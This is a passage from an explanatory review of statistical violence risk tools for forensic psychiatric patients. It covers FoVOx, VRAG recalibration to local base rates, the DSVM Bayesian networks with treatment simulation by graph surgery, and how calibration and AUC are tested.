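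Take as the reference a 36-year-old man with schizophrenia and none of the other factors, and let his two-year baseline be 0.96. That baseline is invented, but the ratios are real. Mr B is the same age and has the same diagnosis. He also has a conviction for a serious assault, a drug use disorder that ended before his admission, and a hospital stay of six years:

$$1.17 - 0.45 + 0.80 - 0.46 = 1.06$$

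The exponential of 1.06 is about 2.9, so his hazard is 2.9 times the reference patient's. His risk is 1 − 0.96^2.9, or about 11%. Multiplying 4% by 2.9 gives nearly the same result, but for a man with 40 times the reference patient's hazard, multiplying would give 160%, while the formula gives 80%.

Cox regression avoids the VRAG's sudden jumps in risk between bands, because a small change in the sum makes only a small change in the risk. It still adds up the factors' separate effects. Wolf and colleagues tested 97 possible interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, and only one passed their strict threshold. This mildly supports adding the effects separately, since 244 violent patients are too few to reveal any but the largest interactions.

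### What FoVOx2 changed

In May 2026, Sivak and colleagues published a new version, fitted to 906 patients who left Swedish forensic care between 2008 and 2023. Unlike the original sample, which included people whom forensic services treated in prison, the new one contained only patients sentenced to forensic care. During follow-up, 172 of them committed another violent offence.

The researchers split personality disorder into antisocial and other types, and let a patient have several diagnoses instead of one main one. They dropped employment and length of stay, neither of which was statistically significant in early analyses. Length of stay may not have been significant because FoVOx2 begins follow-up after all compulsory care has ended, which should shrink any advantage that long-stay patients owed to supervision. The smaller sample could also explain it.

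In FoVOx, five or more earlier admissions were associated with a lower risk, and Wolf and colleagues suggested that services knew these patients and could step in early. FoVOx2 records only whether a patient had any earlier admissions, and here having none is associated with a lower risk. Sivak and colleagues suggest that patients with none offended while ill and untreated, and that treatment then removed much of the danger. Both findings can be true because they compare different groups, but the researchers thought of each explanation after seeing the result.

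One striking addition is clozapine, an antipsychotic that doctors mostly reserve for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. Patients taking it at discharge had a hazard ratio of 0.3 for violent offending (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.6). The drug may not account for all of this 70% lower hazard, because patients on clozapine need regular blood tests and doctors are likely to choose people who will turn up for them.

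Suppose, as an invented example, that clozapine has no effect on violence, and that 4% of cooperative patients and 20% of uncooperative ones offend within two years. If 95 of 100 patients on clozapine are cooperative, but only 30 of 100 other patients are, about five of the first group and 15 of the second will offend. The hazard ratio will be about 0.3, entirely because cooperative patients were more likely to get the drug.

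Douglas and Skeem (2005), in *Violence Risk Assessment*, give three tests for a changeable factor that causes violence. It must come before the violence and raise its likelihood, it must be able to change, and changing it must change the likelihood. FoVOx2 provides evidence on the first two, although clozapine is associated with a lower likelihood of violence. Testing the third requires a trial, or at least a comparison of the same patients on and off the drug. Sivak and colleagues cite other research suggesting that clozapine does reduce violence in people with psychosis, but acknowledge that they did not test causation. So a team can use the prescription to estimate a patient's risk, but can't assume that starting the drug will cut that risk by 70%.

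### Moving a tool to a place with another base rate

All these percentages depend on the sample that produced them. Rossegger and colleagues compared the VRAG's original sample with nine later ones, in which between 13% and 48% of people were violent again. The manual gives 55% for scores from 14 to 20, but the rates in the later samples ranged from 29% to 80%. The studies differed in length and in their definition of violence, which a tribunal would not know from the 55% figure alone.

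One remedy is the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds in a band divided by the odds in the whole sample give that band's likelihood ratio, and multiplying this by the local odds gives a local estimate:

$$\text{local odds in band} = \text{original odds in band} \times \frac{\text{local base-rate odds}}{\text{original base-rate odds}}$$

For the 55% band, the original odds are 55/45, or 1.22, and the base-rate odds are 31/69, or 0.45. In a service where 13% of patients are violent again, the base-rate odds are 13/87, or 0.15. The local odds are then about 0.41, a probability of 29%. One of the nine samples, from a study by Snowden and colleagues, had exactly that base rate over five years, so every band with a usable figure can be checked.

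| VRAG score | Original rate | Adjusted to a 13% base rate | Rate Snowden and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 to −15 | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| −14 to −8 | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| −7 to −1 | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| 0 to 6 | 35% | 15% | 6% |
| 7 to 13 | 44% | 21% | 23% |
| 14 to 20 | 55% | 29% | 29% |
| 21 to 27 | 76% | 51% | 44% |
| 28 or higher | 100% | 100% | 33% |

The adjusted figures are much closer than the original ones in most bands. The method does not work for the top band, because a rate of 100% means infinite odds, which multiplication cannot reduce.

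The adjustment worked less well in Zurich, where Rossegger and colleagues followed 206 men for seven years and 37 of them (18%) were violent again. The original rates predict about 75, and adjusting them to the 18% base rate lowers the prediction to about 51, still well above the actual number. If the VRAG's likelihood ratios had been the same in Zurich as in Ontario, the adjusted predictions would have added up to 37.

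### The dispute over the adjustment

Much of the argument began with scales for sexual offending. In 2004 Doren suggested that evaluators could use the published percentages for two such scales regardless of differences in base rates. Mossman (2006), in *Another Look at Interpreting Risk Categories*, objected that a scale may rank people well in a new population and still give the wrong probabilities there. Donaldson and Wollert argued in 2008 that Bayes' theorem is fundamental to actuarial estimates of sexual reoffending. *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, a later review of the norms for the Static-99, one of the two scales, supports the worry about published percentages. It found that reoffending rates for the same score varied widely from sample to sample.

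Harris and Rice (2013) argued against the remedy in *Bayes and Base Rates*. They argued that Bayes' theorem connects the base rate and the revised rates within a single study. Taking the base rate from one study and expecting the theorem to give the revised rates in another is, in their words, "generally unwarranted", and whether it works has to be tested with data. The objection is a good one, although Harris and Rice helped to develop the VRAG and so had a stake in its published percentages.

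For example, a service might release only men who score below 0 on the VRAG. In the VRAG's original sample, about 12.5% of those men were violent again, compared with 31% overall. Mr B's probability would still be 17% at this service. Its base rate is low only because it kept the high scorers in hospital, and men in Mr B's band are as dangerous as before. Lowering his probability to 6% to account for the base rate would count his low score twice.

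A local base rate therefore adds information only when it reflects something the score does not. If the rate is low because patients get better supervision, police charge fewer people, or the study counts convictions but not charges, then the risk the study measures is lower at every score, and the odds should be reduced. If it is low because the patients have lower scores, the rate for each score band should stay the same. Most real differences have both kinds of cause. The base rate must also cover the same outcome and period as the tool.

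Mossman and the VRAG's developers disagree less than their dispute suggests. Mossman held that turning scores into probabilities requires knowing both the local base rate and how the scale performs in the new population. Harris and Rice asked for evidence on the second point. On either view, a clinician cannot correct a score using only a base rate from a government report.

Researchers can test whether published rates apply locally by scoring local patients and following them up. Wirove and colleagues did this for people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. Based on the patients' VRAG-R scores, the published rates predicted that about 101 of 383 would be convicted of new violence within five years, but only 22 were. The prediction already accounts for their lower scores, so a different mix of patients can't explain the gap.

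The researchers then fitted a new curve by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability directly:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(2.856 - 0.040 \times \text{score})}$$

A score of 32, about average for the top band, gives 17% instead of the published 80%. The curve is imprecise because it is based on only 22 reoffenders, but it is a far better guide for Alberta. A service could similarly recalibrate FoVOx by keeping the hazard ratios and estimating a new baseline. If Mr B's invented baseline rose from 0.96 to 0.98, his risk would fall from 11% to about 6%. Sivak and colleagues recommend recalibrating to local rates before using FoVOx2 in other countries.

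### Fixed and changeable factors

Recalibration cannot show Mr B what he can do to be released. His VRAG score will still be −4 after ten more years of treatment, because nearly every item describes his childhood, his record or the index offence. His two-year risk in FoVOx would fall slightly with age, from 11% to about 8% at 46. Wolf and colleagues, who developed FoVOx, warn against using it to track changes in one patient's risk.

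Douglas and Skeem distinguish risk status, which is how dangerous a person is compared with other people, from risk state, which is how dangerous the same person is now compared with other times. Fixed factors describe much of a person's risk status, but risk state depends on factors that change. Some of these, such as hostility, shift over months or years. Others, such as drug use, can change within a day, so a review every six months may miss changes in them.

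Fixed factors can help a patient. If Mr B scores low, he has scored low since the day he arrived, and a quarrel on the ward or a new doctor who dislikes him can't raise his score. Wolf and colleagues suggest that patients could use a low FoVOx score as evidence when they need to show a tribunal or an ordinary psychiatric service that they are safe. A patient whose fixed factors give him a high score can't lower it, however, because he can't undo a conviction or a childhood apart from his parents.

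Changeable factors give that patient something to work on. The clinical and risk management items of the HCR-20 can improve when he responds to treatment, finds support outside or agrees to a realistic plan. However, he depends on staff to notice and record the improvement. "Lack of insight" can be hard to tell from an honest disagreement about a diagnosis, and staying off drugs on a locked ward is weak evidence that he will stay off them in a flat. Some tools, such as the Violence Risk Scale, try to combine the approaches. Clinicians use the scale to plan treatment, and *Assessing Dynamic Violence Risk* gives reoffending estimates for it, based on 1,338 mostly male North American offenders.

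Improvement on a changeable item helps the public only if the item passes Douglas and Skeem's third test. They give the example of drinking. If alcohol makes a patient lose control, stopping will make him less violent. But he may drink because he spends his evenings with violent friends. If those friends lead him into fights, he can give up alcohol, improve his rating and still be as dangerous as before.

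## Building a Bayesian network for discharge decisions

To help a patient who drinks and gets into fights, a team needs to know whether the alcohol makes him violent or whether violent friends lead him into both. A points scale only adds up factors, so it can't represent the difference. The developers of a Bayesian network represent it in a diagram, where each fact about the patient is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the friends cause both problems, one arrow runs from "friends" to "drinking" and another from "friends" to "violence". If alcohol also makes him violent, a third arrow runs from "drinking" to "violence".

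Constantinou and colleagues built a network of 80 nodes for patients leaving medium secure hospitals in England and Wales, using the cohort of 386 patients described earlier. They called it DSVM-MSS (Decision Support for Violence Management, medium secure services). They wanted it to estimate a patient's risk after discharge and to show how much a particular treatment would reduce that risk.

### How the network calculates a risk

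Every node has a probability table, which gives the chance of each of the node's values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

One of the nodes in DSVM-MSS is violent ideation or intent, which means that the patient thinks about hurting someone or plans to do it. According to the network, 31.5% of patients with violent ideation are violent in the six months after discharge, compared with 9.8% of patients without it. The rate for all patients is 13.73%. That overall rate is an average of the other two, weighted by the size of each group, so it reveals what share of patients have violent ideation. If the share is *p*:

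$$31.5p + 9.8(1-p) = 13.73$$

$$p = \frac{13.73-9.8}{31.5-9.8} = 0.18$$

About 18% of patients therefore have violent ideation. Coid and colleagues, whose longer report covers the same network, give 18.4%. Among 1,000 such patients, the numbers would be:

| | Violent within six months | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent ideation | 57 | 124 | 181 |
| No violent ideation | 80 | 739 | 819 |
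| Total | 137 | 863 | 1,000 |

The top row gives the risk of violence for a patient with violent ideation, 57 in 181. The first column gives the reverse probability, which is Bayes' rule in the form of counts. Of the 137 patients who become violent, 57, or about 42%, had violent ideation. The other 58% had none, so it is risky to rely on the absence of violent thoughts. A team can also reason backwards like this after an assault to work out what probably led to it.

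Backward reasoning becomes more useful when an outcome has several possible causes. Learning that a patient has been violent raises the probability of violent ideation from 18% to 42%. If a blood test then shows that he had taken cocaine, that probability may fall, because the cocaine could explain the violence. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

The network can also give an answer when facts are missing. Suppose, as an invented example, that an arrow runs from delusions to violent ideation, and that 40% of patients with delusions have violent ideation. If nobody has asked a deluded patient about violent thoughts, his risk is an average of the two known risks:

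$$0.4 \times 31.5\% + 0.6 \times 9.8\% = 18.5\%$$

If he then tells a psychologist that he thinks about attacking someone, his risk rises to 31.5%. His delusions no longer affect the estimate, because in this diagram they lead to violence only through violent ideation. Leaving out a direct arrow from delusions to violence assumes that this is true of patients, which it may not be.

The same method works for any number of nodes. The probability of a complete set of facts is the product of one entry from each table:

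$$P(\text{all the facts}) = \prod_{\text{nodes}} P(\text{node} \mid \text{the nodes that point to it})$$

To assess a patient, the software in effect calculates this product for every possible combination of facts. It discards the combinations that contradict what staff know, then calculates what share of the remaining probability belongs to combinations that include violence.

The network infers some missing facts more accurately than others. When Constantinou and colleagues used information from discharge to predict facts about the next six months, the AUC was 0.833 for violent ideation but 0.638 for self-control. The 95% confidence interval for self-control ran from 0.419 to 0.857, so the network may have been no better than chance at predicting it. A risk estimate looks the same whether it is based on inferred or known facts. A patient about whom staff know nothing gets an estimate of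 13.73%, and so might a patient they know well whose strengths offset his problems.

The calculation can at least show whether a missing fact is worth finding out. Asking the first patient about violent thoughts would change his estimated risk to either 31.5% or 9.8%. If the team would make the same plan at either figure, the answer will not affect the decision.

### From hospital records to a diagram

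Jeremy Coid, a forensic psychiatrist, and Mark Freestone, a forensic psychologist, decided where the arrows in DSVM-MSS should go. Both co-authored the paper. They followed a procedure that the team had already used for DSVM-P, a network about released prisoners. A decision scientist turned the clinicians' views into a diagram and showed them how entering one fact changed the probabilities of others. They revised the diagram until they agreed.

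In *Risk assessment and risk management of violent reoffending among prisoners*, Constantinou, Freestone and colleagues (2015) explain why they did not use software to find the network's arrows from the data. Even 953 prisoners were too few for software to find the structure of such a large network. Software also can't find a cause that nobody recorded. For example, if hospital records on head injuries leave out how serious each injury was and how doctors treated it, a network based on the records alone will connect the remaining facts in misleading ways.

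The hospital data also had the opposite problem, with many questionnaire items that overlapped or contradicted each other. The clinicians merged these into composite variables. "Personal resources", for instance, combines steady income, suitable work, positive life goals, coping skills and organised leisure activities. The published rule seems backwards. It gives a "yes" for personal resources to a patient who lacks four or five of these, and a "no" to a patient who has them all. If this is only a labelling error, it may not affect the predictions, since the network learns from the data how each label relates to the others. But it would mislead a clinician who read the label, and the paper invites other researchers to rebuild the network from these rules.

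Next, the clinicians had to keep the probability tables small enough to fill. They thought eight factors led directly to violence: anger, hostility, self-control, violent ideation, hazardous drinking, and the use of cannabis, cocaine and stimulants. Anger and hostility each have three values (no, partly and yes) and the other six have two, which makes 576 kinds of patient. Violence can be present or absent for each kind, so the table would need 1,152 entries. With only 386 patients, at least 190 of the 576 kinds would have nobody in them.

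The clinicians therefore added three intermediate nodes. "Aggression" combines anger and hostility, "uncontrolled aggression" combines aggression and self-control, and "disinhibition" combines the drinking and the three drugs. This part of the network then predicts violence from only uncontrolled aggression, disinhibition and violent ideation. These three variables give 12 kinds of patient and 24 entries, with an average of 32 patients of each kind. But only 53 patients were violent in the first six months, an average of between four and five of each kind.

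The clinicians wrote the tables for the intermediate nodes themselves. Their table for aggression works like this:

| | Not hostile | Partly hostile | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not angry** | Low | Half low, half high | Half low, half very high |
| **Partly angry** | Half low, half high | High | Half high, half very high |
| **Angry** | Half low, half very high | Half high, half very high | Very high |

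"Half low, half high" means a 50% chance of each. The table for uncontrolled aggression then treats "high" and "very high" the same, so the distinction the clinicians made cannot affect the risk of violence by this route.

Disinhibition is even cruder, because using any one of the four substances is enough to switch it on. A patient who only smokes cannabis gets the same value as one who also uses cocaine and stimulants and drinks heavily. If the second patient gives up everything except cannabis, his value does not change, which is a weakness in a tool for judging what treatment would achieve.

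The team estimated most of the other tables from the data, using expectation maximisation to handle gaps in the records. This method starts with a rough guess at every table and uses the guess to fill each gap with a probability. If 42% of violent patients have violent ideation, a violent patient with no record either way counts as 0.42 of a patient with it and 0.58 of a patient without it. The software recalculates the tables from these fractions, fills the gaps again and repeats until the tables stop changing. The method assumes that, given the facts on record, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on what the missing answer would have been. That assumption would fail if patients hid their violent thoughts from staff.

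The hospital study had no suitable data on drug and alcohol dependence or on three kinds of treatment, so the team took these data from 594 people with mental health problems in the prisoner study. Neither study covered dependence on heroin or other opiates, so the clinicians looked at the tables for other substances and estimated that 23% of heroin users and 16% of other opiate users were dependent.

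Finally, the clinicians checked whether the network behaved sensibly. For example, they considered whether it was reasonable for violent ideation to raise the risk from 13.73% to 31.5%. This check can catch a gross error. But the same clinicians had drawn the network's arrows, so a mistaken belief could have shaped the network and then made its results look right. They also had no margin of error for the estimates. If about 70 of the 386 patients had violent ideation, and 22 of those were violent, the 31.5% could easily be wrong by 11 percentage points in either direction.

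### How well it predicts violence

Constantinou and colleagues tested the network by leaving out each patient in turn, estimating the tables from the other 385 and predicting the outcome for the patient left out. They then compared the network's AUCs with published results for three other instruments in the same cohort: the HCR-20, the SAPROF (a list of 17 factors that may protect against violence, such as self-control and a supportive social network) and the PANSS, which measures symptoms of mental illness. For the HCR-20, the researchers used the sum of the item ratings, although clinicians are not supposed to add them up.

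| Outcome and period | DSVM-MSS | HCR-20 total | SAPROF total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violence, 0–6 months | 0.691 (0.619–0.764) | 0.728 (0.658–0.797) | 0.764 (0.705–0.823) |
| Any violence, 0–12 months | 0.708 (0.656–0.761) | 0.701 (0.638–0.765) | 0.692 (0.631–0.753) |
| Violent conviction, 0–6 months | 0.845 (0.784–0.907) | 0.878 (0.817–0.939) | 0.814 (0.704–0.923) |
| Violent conviction, 0–12 months | 0.797 (0.710–0.884) | 0.685 (0.519–0.850) | 0.674 (0.517–0.832) |

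The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Constantinou and colleagues compared the network with 13 scales, for two outcomes and two periods, 52 comparisons in all. The network was significantly better in 13 comparisons and never significantly worse. Eight of those 13 comparisons were against the PANSS or parts of it, and the other five were against parts of the HCR-20 and SAPROF. With so many comparisons, a few of the 13 significant results could be due to chance. The team concludes that the network brings "moderate to significant improvements" in predictive accuracy, but these results do not show that it is better than the HCR-20 or the SAPROF, because it never significantly beat the total score of either.

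The largest gap in the table, 0.797 against 0.685 for convictions over 12 months, depends on very few people. Nine patients had a violent conviction by six months and 20 by 12 months. An AUC is an average over the people who have the outcome, so each of the 20 can add up to 0.05 to it. If two or three of them had received top scores on the HCR-20 instead of bottom scores, the gap would have disappeared.

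The network also had an advantage in the 12-month result, which combines two sets of predictions. It predicted the first six months using only information available at discharge, and the next six using information that researchers gathered at the six-month interviews. A team deciding on a discharge cannot know how the patient will be doing six months later, so the 0.797 overstates how well the network would help with that decision.

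The paper does not say whether the 12-month results for the other instruments also used the later interviews. Coid and colleagues suggest that those instruments became less accurate because ratings of changeable factors have a "shelf life" of about six months, which would make sense if the ratings dated from discharge. In that case, the network may have been more accurate because it had newer information, not because it combined information better. Over the first six months, the HCR-20 had the higher AUC for both outcomes.

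The published figures are inconsistent. In the report by Coid and colleagues, the 12-month AUC for convictions is 0.717 for the HCR-20 and 0.830 for the SAPROF, while the network's is still 0.797, which places it second.

Leaving out one patient at a time stops a patient's own outcome from affecting the tables that predict it, but the team had already settled the arrows and composite variables with the whole cohort available. The developers say they reconsidered arrows in the prisoner network when the data showed no effect, and they built the hospital network in much the same way. Coid and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison with other instruments, because those had the same limitation. That is hard to accept for the HCR-20, whose total is a plain sum of ratings, with no weights to fit to these patients.

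The network also takes many of its inputs from competing instruments. To fill in every node, a clinician would first have to rate much of the HCR-20, SAPROF and PANSS. Even with all that information and a causal diagram, the network did no better over the first six months than a simple total of the items on one checklist.

The individual probabilities are less reliable than the AUCs. Coid and colleagues report how much each fact changes the network's estimated risk of a violent conviction, and some of the estimates swing wildly between one half-year and the next:

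| Known fact | Risk in months 0–6 | Risk in months 6–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Female | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| No earlier serious offence | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The cohort included only 43 women, so a rate of 6.8% represents about three of them. Coid and colleagues call the higher risk for women in the second period counterintuitive, and chance is the most likely explanation. The zeros are more worrying, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities and no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. If the 0.0% for women is exact rather than rounded, the network would give a zero probability of conviction within six months even for a woman who was hostile and planning an attack. Developers can avoid this by starting every entry in a table slightly above zero.

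### Simulating a treatment

The figures of 31.5% and 9.8% do not show that a therapy which ended a patient's violent thoughts would reduce his risk to 9.8%, because patients with and without such thoughts may differ in other ways. In the earlier invented example, clozapine had no effect, yet patients taking it offended less often (about 5% against 15%) because more of them were cooperative.

In a diagram of that example, arrows run from cooperation to both clozapine and violence. When a clinician enters "on clozapine", the network works backwards along the first arrow and raises the probability that the patient is cooperative to 95%, which lowers the estimated risk of violence. The lower estimate is correct for a patient who already takes clozapine, but wrong as a forecast of what would happen if a doctor prescribed the drug, because a prescription does not make a patient cooperative.

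Constantinou and colleagues solve this with "graph surgery", a method they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Before simulating a treatment, they delete every arrow that points to it. Choosing the treatment then reveals nothing about the patient, and only its effects remain. With *c* standing for whether the patient is cooperative, the two calculations are:

$$P(\text{violent} \mid \text{patient is on the drug}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{drug}) \times P(\text{violent} \mid \text{drug}, c)$$

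$$P(\text{violent} \mid \text{doctor gives the drug}) = \sum_c P(c) \times P(\text{violent} \mid \text{drug}, c)$$

In the example, the 100 patients on clozapine and the 100 others differ only in the share who were cooperative. Of those on clozapine, 95 were cooperative, compared with 30 of the others, so 62.5% of all 200 patients were cooperative. The rate of violence was 4% for cooperative patients and 20% for the rest, with or without the drug. If doctors gave the drug to everybody, the rate of violence would be 0.625 × 4% + 0.375 × 20% = 10%. It would also be 10% if they gave it to nobody, so the simulation correctly shows that the drug has no effect on violence.

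The software gets this right only because the diagram includes cooperation. If the developers had left it out, or nobody had measured it, there would have been no arrow to cut, and the software would have attributed the whole difference between 15% and 5% to clozapine. For the answer to be causal, the diagram must include enough of the factors that affect both who gets treatment and who becomes violent, and a large dataset does not make up for a missing one.

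The arrows must also point the right way, and data like these often don't show which way that is. Suppose that patients who drink heavily tend to be hostile. A network can match the records perfectly with an arrow from drinking to hostility or with the arrow reversed, and either way it gives the same risk for a patient who drinks. But it predicts that alcohol treatment will reduce hostility only if the arrow runs from drinking to hostility. Choosing the right direction requires outside knowledge, such as which came first or what happened in a trial.

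The data must also include both treated and untreated patients who are otherwise similar. If every patient with severe alcohol dependence received treatment, nobody can learn from the records how such patients fare without it.

DSVM-MSS has a more basic problem, because the hospital study recorded nothing about the results of particular treatments. Coid and colleagues say it was therefore "not possible to provide risk management decision support" with the hospital network. The journal paper nevertheless presents simulating treatment as one of the model's most important features, and the team did this by importing the effects of anger management, drug treatment and alcohol treatment from the prisoner network. Those effects would apply to forensic patients only if the treatments were similar and worked equally well for both groups. Discharged patients may already have had years of treatment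 in hospital, so another course might help them less.

The prisoner network does not prove that the treatments work either. Coid and colleagues "assume" that treatments change the risk factors and are not merely associated with them. A randomised trial would test this assumption, because random allocation stops a patient's cooperation and other characteristics from affecting who receives treatment. Randomisation removes in practice the influences on treatment that deleting arrows removes in the network, as well as any that the network omits.

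### The prisoner network

DSVM-P, the source of those treatment effects, estimates the risk of a violent reconviction over any chosen period. Constantinou and colleagues built it from interviews and police records for 953 people sentenced to at least two years in prison for violent or sexual offences. They report an AUC of 0.78 (0.745–0.815), compared with 0.717 for the VRAG and 0.665 for the HCR-20 in the same group. The sample was larger than the hospital network's and included more reconvictions, so the evidence of an advantage is stronger.

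DSVM-P's advantage shrank when its developers tried it on 52,643 other prisoners. Coid and colleagues report that the AUC fell to 0.696 (0.691–0.700), though DSVM-P was still slightly more accurate than the other instruments they had tested on those prisoners. The new data lacked many of the clinical facts, so the team had to leave out or approximate parts of the network. A fuller version might have done better, but a service with incomplete records would face the same difficulty.

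For the treatment simulations, the team estimated the five-year risk of violence for a person with one active problem and three inactive ones.

| Treatment | Risk without treatment | Risk with full response | Reduction from these two figures | Reduction stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric treatment | 42.9% | 24.5% | 43% | 42.9% |
| Alcohol treatment | 13.9% | 7.9% | 43% | 24.4% |
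| Drug treatment | 10.3% | 8.2% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Anger management | 14.4% | 13.8% | 4% | 4.3% |

The stated reductions for alcohol and drug treatment do not match the risks listed beside them. If the risks are right, alcohol treatment reduces violence by as large a proportion as psychiatric treatment does, rather than by a much smaller one. Coid and colleagues repeat the 24.4% in their report. A service that relied on the stated percentages could fund the wrong treatment.

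The low figure for anger management may reflect how the study measured anger. Interviewers asked people how angry they felt during the interview, and a prisoner might have been angry about being interviewed. When all four problems were active at once, no single treatment made a meaningful difference.

Sparse data also produced at least one result that few clinicians would believe. The network estimates a five-year risk of 64% for people with high danger levels for aggression and mental illness, but only 26% if they also have a high danger level for substance misuse. Constantinou and colleagues suggest that this combination might identify disturbed people with little motive or capacity for violence, and say that the result needs more study. A simpler explanation seems to be that they had too few cases to estimate every combination properly, a limitation they acknowledge.

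### Trying it with clinicians

Coid and colleagues showed DSVM-P to 20 professionals at two conferences and let them try it on a case. The 15 who filled in the questionnaire rated the relevance of DSVM-P's questions at 4.5 out of 5 on average. They were less sure that it was more useful than tools like the HCR-20 (3.5) or that it would save time (3.4). One wrote that it would be more useful only if clinicians completed it "instead of, not in addition to" the existing tools. Another said that the numbers were confusing and asked for an explanation of the percentage. None of them had to defend a DSVM-P estimate before a tribunal, and they were probably keener on new software than most professionals, since they had stopped at a conference stall to try it.

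In their 2016 report, Coid and colleagues judged it "too early" to use either network as a clinical tool. They had tested DSVM-MSS only on the cohort used to build it. *Managing uncertainty in the clinical prediction of risk of harm* (Duggan and Jones, 2017) proposed a Bayesian approach for forensic mental health more generally and illustrated it with the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram.

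Coid and colleagues proposed three further studies. Researchers would first apply a network to old records of discharged patients, without knowing what had happened to them. An independent team would then test DSVM-P on a large new group of violent offenders, since tools tend to perform better in studies by their own developers. Finally, a trial would assign some forensic services at random to use a network alongside their usual assessment, and follow their patients for two years. Only the trial could show whether patients are less violent when their teams have a network to guide treatment.

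## Testing how accurate a tool is

A trial like that is the hardest test of a tool, and it makes sense only after three easier ones. Researchers should first check that the tool ranks patients correctly by risk, then that its probabilities match how often patients are violent, and then that both results hold for patients whose data were not used to build it. In forensic psychiatry, researchers have checked ranking dozens of times but have rarely done the other tests.

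### Why good ranking is not enough

In an invented example, two tools sort 400 patients into the same four groups of 100.

| Group | Tool A's prediction | Tool B's prediction | Patients who become violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 5% | 5 |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 10 |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 20 |
| All 400 | 130 patients | 37 patients | 37 |

Both tools put the patients in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.72. That equals the best pooled result in the review by Ogonah and colleagues. But Tool A predicts 130 violent patients instead of 37, and it gives a 60% risk to patients whose real rate is 20%.

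A calibration plot shows the error. Predicted risk is on the horizontal axis and the observed rate is on the vertical axis, so a well-calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. Tool B's points lie on the diagonal, while all four of Tool A's lie below it.

Two numbers summarise the plot. The calibration intercept measures whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Zero is ideal, and a negative intercept means the predictions are too high. To correct them, the predicted odds are multiplied by the exponential of the intercept. Tool A's intercept is about −1.75, so its odds are multiplied by about 0.17. A prediction of 60% means odds of 1.5, which fall to about 0.26, or a risk of 21%.

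The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are too spread out, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the tool exaggerates the differences between patients, so its high predicted risks are too high and its low ones too low. This often happens when a model has picked up chance patterns in the sample used to build it. Tool A's slope is close to 1, so multiplying all its predicted risks by the same number nearly corrects them.

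Researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, with violence counted as 1 and no violence as 0. Lower is better. Tool A scores 0.149 and Tool B 0.079. But giving all 400 patients the base rate of 9.25% would score 0.084, which beats Tool A and nearly matches Tool B without telling any patient apart from any other. For a base rate *p*, the score from this uninformative guess is:

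$$p(1-p)$$

When violence is rare, that figure is always small, so a low Brier score means little until someone compares it with the guess.

### Tests on discharged patients

Ogonah and colleagues found 50 studies that tested 36 tools on 10,460 patients after discharge. The patients came from 12 rich countries, and 88% were men. The reviewers pooled results on violent reoffending only from studies that had at least 100 patients and were done by independent researchers.

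| Tool | Studies | Lowest and highest AUC | Pooled AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten historical items of the HCR-20 | 3 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) |
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.57–0.74 | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.54–0.69 | 0.64 (0.53–0.73) |

The intervals overlap too much to show which tool is best. The Static-99 was also at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to predict sexual reoffending.

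Across all the studies of violent reoffending, including small ones and those by a tool's own authors, AUCs ranged from 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.86. Much of that spread probably comes from small samples, because 19 of the 50 studies had fewer than 100 patients. If 12 of 100 patients reoffend, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by about 0.08.

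The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias. They used PROBAST, a checklist for studies of prediction models on which one bad answer puts a whole study in the "high" category. Most failed on their statistical analysis, often because they had not checked calibration, which is whether the tool's predicted probabilities were right. Only the study that produced FoVOx reported it. The reviewers acknowledge that a checklist written for general medicine may be too strict here and that it barely distinguishes one study from another. A high rating therefore does not mean that a study's AUC is wrong.

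Evidence on the VRAG's successor, the VRAG-R, has the same gap. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies of 3,932 people, mostly white men with criminal convictions. The AUC was 0.72 for violent reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending, although the VRAG-R's developers recommend it for sex offenders too. All 15 studies were at high risk of bias, and only two reported even a basic test of calibration.

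For violent reoffending, the AUCs in that review differed no more than chance would explain, so the VRAG-R seems to rank people about equally well in different countries. Its percentages are much less reliable. In the Alberta study, which is one of the 15 in the review, the published rates predicted more than four times as many violent convictions as there were. A court that heard only that the tool had been "validated" with an AUC of 0.72 would not know that its percentages could be so far off.

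### How much the changeable items add

In Ogonah and colleagues' review, the ten historical items of the HCR-20 ranked people by risk at least as well as all 20 items did. Adding the clinical and risk management items, which take the most time and judgement, did not visibly improve the ranking.

*Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* covered 452 women. The historical items of the HCR-20's third version had an AUC of 0.81 for predicting violence in hospital, compared with 0.76 for the whole tool. Adding a supplement designed for women lowered the whole tool's AUC to 0.73.

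The second study used the START (Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability), which has 20 changeable items that the assessor rates both as strengths and as vulnerabilities. *Predictive Validity of the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* (Troquete, van den Brink and colleagues, 2014) analysed treating staff's ratings of 188 Dutch forensic outpatients. Neither the vulnerabilities nor the strengths improved on a prediction from historical factors. The clinician's final judgement of low, medium or high risk helped over six months, bringing the AUC to 0.67. Over three months, the period the START's manual recommends, the AUC was 0.64 and the judgement made no significant difference of its own.

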